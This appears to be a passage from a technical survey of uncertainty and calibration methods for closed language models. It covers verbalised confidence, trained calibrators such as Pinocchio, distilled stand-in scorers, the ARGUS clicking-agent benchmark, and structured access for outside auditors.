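Verbalised confidence is the substitute that takes the least extra computation, because the model only has to add a number such as 85 percent to its answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared these numbers with the probabilities that chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, assigned to their answers. On trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA's common misconceptions, the stated numbers were usually better calibrated. They often had about half the ECE, though that can still be a large error, since half of 0.30 is 0.15. Post-training had probably distorted the probabilities, which made them a weak baseline.

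Models tend to state the same few high confidence values whatever the question. Some methods, such as DiNCo, described by Wang and Zhang, counter this by making the model rate alternative answers too. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Canberra" a confidence of 0.9, "Sydney" 0.8 and "Melbourne" 0.5. Only one can be the capital, but the confidences add up to 2.2, so DiNCo divides by 2.2 and gets 0.41 for "Canberra". It then averages this with the agreement among sampled answers. If six of ten samples say "Canberra", the final confidence is 0.50. The full formula also gives less weight to alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer. In Wang and Zhang's tests on four models, no method was best everywhere, but those that compare candidate answers or combine several signals generally did well.

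Developers can also train a model to state better numbers. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on the stated confidence at all. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

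The average reward is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the answer's chance of being right, p. For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, and stating 1.0 gives 0.40. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This method requires training the model, which most customers of a closed model cannot do.

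### Stated confidence from AI judges

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) used up to 18 models to judge texts written by other systems. The judges came from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and several open-weight developers. Each judge decided whether a text met a criterion, such as being faithful to its source, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 under written guidance on what the numbers mean. Hsiao then added to the prompt a warning that the judge had been overconfident in past evaluations and an instruction to argue for "true", then for "false", before deciding.

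Ten closed models judged 2,700 examples of factual faithfulness with and without the additions. The table shows seven of the models. The calibration error is an ECE with equal numbers of examples in each bin, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on true and false cases.

| Judge | Calibration error before | After | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% | −2.4 points |
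| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 5.9% | −1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% | −0.3 |

Calibration error fell for all ten models. Sonnet 4.5 ended with the lowest error, though the paper reports its drop as from 9.1 to 3.3 percent in the table of results and from 8.9 to 3.8 percent in a figure. On average, the additions lowered balanced accuracy by 1.8 points for the five older models and raised it by 0.7 points for the five newer ones.

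The warning produced almost all of the improvement in calibration. Alone, it lowered the error by 4.5 points for the older models and 3.6 for the newer ones, while the debate alone changed it by at most 0.2 points. The warning's wording doesn't depend on the judge's actual record, so it works like a fixed downward correction and could worsen the calibration of an underconfident model. The newer models were not better calibrated than the older ones. With both the warning and the debate, their errors averaged 7.9 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for the older models.

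Hsiao also compared stated confidence with G-Eval, using human ratings of summaries and four GPT models that return logprobs. In G-Eval, the model gives a rating on a short scale, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. On subjective criteria, G-Eval's agreement with the human ratings held up better than stated confidence's with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but worse with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The overall agreement of stated confidence with the human ratings rose steadily from one model to the next, while G-Eval's fluctuated.

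This is a good reason to prefer stated confidence when a newer GPT model grades summaries, but a much weaker reason to prefer it for factual questions. A model grading a summary can read the source and assesses someone else's text, whereas a model answering from memory has to assess what it remembers. The comparison with G-Eval also measured agreement with human ratings rather than calibration, and included only two newer models.

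### Comparing several answers

Agreement (the share of samples that match the answer being tested) and discrete semantic entropy both need only text, but they require extra generations.

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, found that agreement between a model's answers can fail as an uncertainty estimate on hard questions. They drew ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 700 hard questions in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and general knowledge. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.477 and semantic entropy 0.476, both slightly worse than guessing, and drawing 40 answers didn't help. With the same software, semantic entropy reached 0.740 on TriviaQA. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.489 on questions where the model was right 25 percent of the time.

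Hayes and colleagues suggest two causes. The language model may follow the same wrong line of reasoning in every sample, and the entailment model, which was trained on pairs of short sentences, may be unable to compare answers several paragraphs long. Customers can avoid the second problem by comparing only the final answers. The method can still work on reasoning tasks, since agreement ranked answers well in Del and colleagues' test of reasoning models.

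Access to the internals wouldn't necessarily have helped with these questions, since Llama's average logprob had an AUROC of 0.413, which is below the chance level of 0.5. Results for single subjects are too noisy to interpret, because Llama got only 2 of 100 questions right on one benchmark and 3 of 100 on another.

### A stand-in that reads the answer

When a closed model's logits are unavailable, an open-weight model's logits can be used instead. A crude way to use such a stand-in is to sample answers from it and measure how much they vary. Hayes and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and got an AUROC of 0.47 for predicting whether other models' answers were right, which is no better than chance.

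A better way is to have the stand-in score the answer that the closed model gave. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, do this in three steps:

1. Collect about 1,000 answers from the closed model to 100 prompts, half of them similar to the test questions.
2. Fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate those answers. A second network learns to tell the imitations from the originals, and the stand-in learns to fool it.
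3. Give the stand-in a new question together with the closed model's answer, read its logits at each token of the answer, and average the scores of the most doubtful tokens.

Cui and colleagues' token score uses logits because softmax discards their overall level. Logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as logits of 4 and 2 (0.88 and 0.12). One part of the score divides the number of top tokens by the sum of their logits, after adding 1 to each logit. This gives 0.05 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second, so the second counts as more uncertain. A theoretical weakness is that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so training doesn't directly fix the overall level. Only experiments can establish whether that level carries information about errors.

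On GPT-4's answers, the small Llama model with imitation training had an AUROC of 0.808 on TruthfulQA, 0.699 on biomedical questions and 0.689 on TriviaQA. The best method based on sampling GPT-4 itself had 0.661, 0.658 and 0.576, respectively. Without imitation training, the same Llama model reached 0.778 on TruthfulQA. Imitation training added only 0.02 to 0.03 for each of the three closed or large models in that test, so most of the advantage came from running the answer through another model.

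This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that a model generally predicts its own correctness no better than an unrelated model does. A stand-in with 3 billion parameters may still flag a correct but obscure fact as an error, because it may assign that fact as low a probability as a false one. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the stand-in would probably raise more false alarms on a current model that can recall many more facts.

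### A calibrator trained on other models' errors

Hayes and colleagues trained their own method, Pinocchio, by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 32,419 labelled answers from seven models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-397B. They took the questions from 20 benchmarks, 11 of which include images, and chose the benchmarks mostly so that strong models would get a fair number of questions wrong. Pinocchio's input is the question, the answer, and the names of the benchmark and the model. Its output is one of two tokens that stand for "correct" and "incorrect", and the probability of the first is the confidence score.

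On new questions answered by the same seven models, its AUROC was 0.862. The table compares it with other scores on a matched set of 1,953 answers, but the figures for the decision model Jev cover only text questions.

| Score | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence after Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
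| Jev | 0.666 | 0.240 | 0.133 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio ranks answers far better than the alternatives, which explains its low Brier score. Its calibration is less impressive. Recalibrated stated confidence had about a third of Pinocchio's ECE, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

Pinocchio's headline AUROC of 0.862 overstates how well it would work in everyday use. Without the names of the benchmark and the model, the AUROC fell to 0.813. Most of that loss came from removing the benchmark's name, which indicates how hard a question is likely to be and doesn't come with a customer's question. When Pinocchio ranked different models' answers to the same question, which kept difficulty constant, its AUROC was 0.726 over 397 questions. Pinocchio therefore detects something in the answer itself, but much less than the headline figure implies.

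Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.814 on answers from thirteen models that were absent from its training data. It ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released after Pinocchio was trained. Hayes and colleagues left out the model's name when scoring unfamiliar models. If they kept the benchmark's name, some of this performance also depends on that name.

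Transfer to unseen models required a varied training set. Training on answers from only the four strongest models gave an average AUROC of 0.649 on eleven unseen models, and adding answers from three weaker models raised it to 0.814. Calibration transferred poorly, with an average ECE of 0.259 on four unseen open-weight models, though Platt scaling on 100 labelled answers lowered it to 0.076.

Pinocchio takes about a tenth of a second to run on one GPU, and a text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters ranked answers about as well as the full one. The main practical limit is that the standard version reads only 800 characters of an answer, so it can't detect errors later in the answer. Performance also varied widely by subject, with an AUROC of 0.958 on one mixed benchmark and 0.653 on graduate-level science questions.

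When many answers are wrong, a high AUROC saves reviewers less work than one might expect. About 53 percent of the answers in the matched set were right. To raise that to 95 percent, reviewers would have to check about 79 percent of the answers, starting with Pinocchio's lowest scores. The paper gives 100 percent for reviewers who check in random order, but about 89 percent would be enough if they correct every error they find. With a perfect ranking, they would need to check 42 percent.

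### From open-weight to closed models

Kumar and colleagues test most directly whether a method that works on open-weight models also works on closed ones. Their benchmark of clicking agents, ARGUS, covers the 16 open-weight combinations of model and dataset, as well as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same four datasets.

Only eight of the benchmark's 27 scores run on the closed models. Of the others, 13 need logits, hidden states or attention weights directly, and six combine samples or self-assessment with token probabilities. Of the eight that do run, four compare sampled clicks, two are versions of stated confidence, and two rephrase the instruction or alter the image to test whether the click moves. One of the four sampling scores is labeled CCP, for claim-conditioned probability, but this version uses no token probabilities and is simply the share of samples that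 land near the main click.

The open-weight results give an idea of how much performance drops without access to the internals. The best hidden-state score had an average AUROC of 0.83 over the 16 combinations, while the best of the eight text-only scores averaged about 0.75. Lack of access explains only part of this gap, because the leading hidden-state scores were also trained on labelled clicks.

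Kumar and colleagues then ranked the scores by AUROC in each combination and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Comparison | Scores ranked | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same open-weight model, different dataset | 27 | 0.79 |
| Different open-weight model, same dataset | 27 | 0.69 |
| All pairs of open-weight combinations | 27 | 0.705 |
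| Different open-weight model, same dataset | 8 | 0.616 |
| Open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B and a closed model, same dataset | 8 | 0.08 |
| All pairs of closed combinations | 8 | 0.127 |

Comparing 0.705 with 0.08 overstates the gap, because the two figures come from rankings of different sets of scores. Comparing 0.616 with 0.08 is fairer and still shows a large drop. The last row changes how to interpret that drop, because rankings hardly carried over between closed combinations either. An evaluator therefore can't solve the problem by testing on one closed model and applying the result to another.

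Some of the instability is noise. Two unrelated rankings of eight scores often have a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance, and the 12 correlations that average 0.08 ranged from −0.76 to 0.88. Some of the scores were also so close together that small errors could reorder them. For GPT-5.4 on a dataset of professional software, all eight AUROCs lay between 0.649 and 0.735. Even so, the 95 percent interval for the average correlation runs from −0.22 to 0.37, well below 0.616.

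On the closed models, the share of samples near the main click ranked errors best in six of the 12 combinations, and stated confidence ranked them best in the other six. Anyone who saw only the open-weight results would have discarded stated confidence. The simpler version of stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.54 on open-weight models specialised in clicking, 0.60 on general open-weight models and 0.68 on the closed models.

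The highest AUROC on any closed model, 0.966 for Gemini's stated confidence on one dataset, needs checking. It was this high because nearly all the confidence values were at the extremes. Of 273 clicks, 148 (54 percent) had the maximum uncertainty of 1.0, and only 2 percent of those were right. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a real signal, but they also report that Gemini left out its confidence on about half of its calls, which is a similar share. They say they recorded these cases as missing. If any step of the analysis instead turned missing values into zero confidence, the AUROC would partly measure whether Gemini had completed its reply.

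The test also differs from ordinary use because the closed models had one attempt and no tools. GPT-5.4 clicked correctly 36.7 percent of the time on the professional software, compared with 85.4 percent when it could crop and enlarge the screenshot. The score that works best under the test's conditions may not work best when the model has these tools.

### What outside evaluators can check

Most published tests of probes, distances and layer scores use open-weight models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. A score can perform differently on a larger model, even one from the same family. On the professional software, the best sampling score had an AUROC of 0.817 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.505 with the 72-billion-parameter one, which Kumar and colleagues ran in a compressed form. Hidden-state scores changed much less between the two models. They may also work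 well in closed models, but outsiders can't test this.

If a provider published the AUROC of an internal probe, an outside evaluator could recompute it from a list of scores and labels, but couldn't confirm that the provider had kept the test questions out of training or that the tested model is the one customers use. Evaluators can check text-only scores themselves, which is a strong argument for reporting them alongside any internal score.

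Changes to an interface can also interrupt a series of measurements. Since Google withdrew logprobs, nobody outside the company can compare the perplexity of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers with that of its successor. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI cut the number of alternatives per token from 20 to 5, which affects any entropy computed from them. Text-only methods are more portable, but they can still fail. Claude gave about 10 percent of its clicks in the wrong units until Kumar and colleagues lengthened the prompt. An evaluation should therefore report how many replies the software failed to read, since dropping them can change accuracy and calibration.

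Structured access is a proposed compromise in which the provider keeps the weights but lets approved outsiders use more of the model than customers can. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to work with a model's internals, and they discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. For uncertainty scores, the smallest step would be to give evaluators the logprobs of final answers. A larger step would be to run an evaluator's probe on the provider's servers and return only the score.

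Providers probably withhold logprobs for reasons such as fear of distillation and of revealing a model's design, and these reasons apply even more strongly to hidden states. Returning only probe scores doesn't fully remove the risk. A linear probe's raw output is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so if the hidden state has 4,096 entries, an evaluator who could run 4,096 independent probes on one answer could solve for all of them. To prevent this, the provider would have to limit the number of probes per answer or round the outputs. A provider that also uses probes to detect misuse could object that outsiders might learn to evade them.

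Providers would also have to accept slower serving, and evaluators would need the same version of the model throughout their tests. A provider might therefore have to keep an old model in memory for a few users after customers have moved to a new one. It could reduce the expense by running the evaluators' questions in scheduled batches. This would be enough to measure calibration, but not to test a score in live use.
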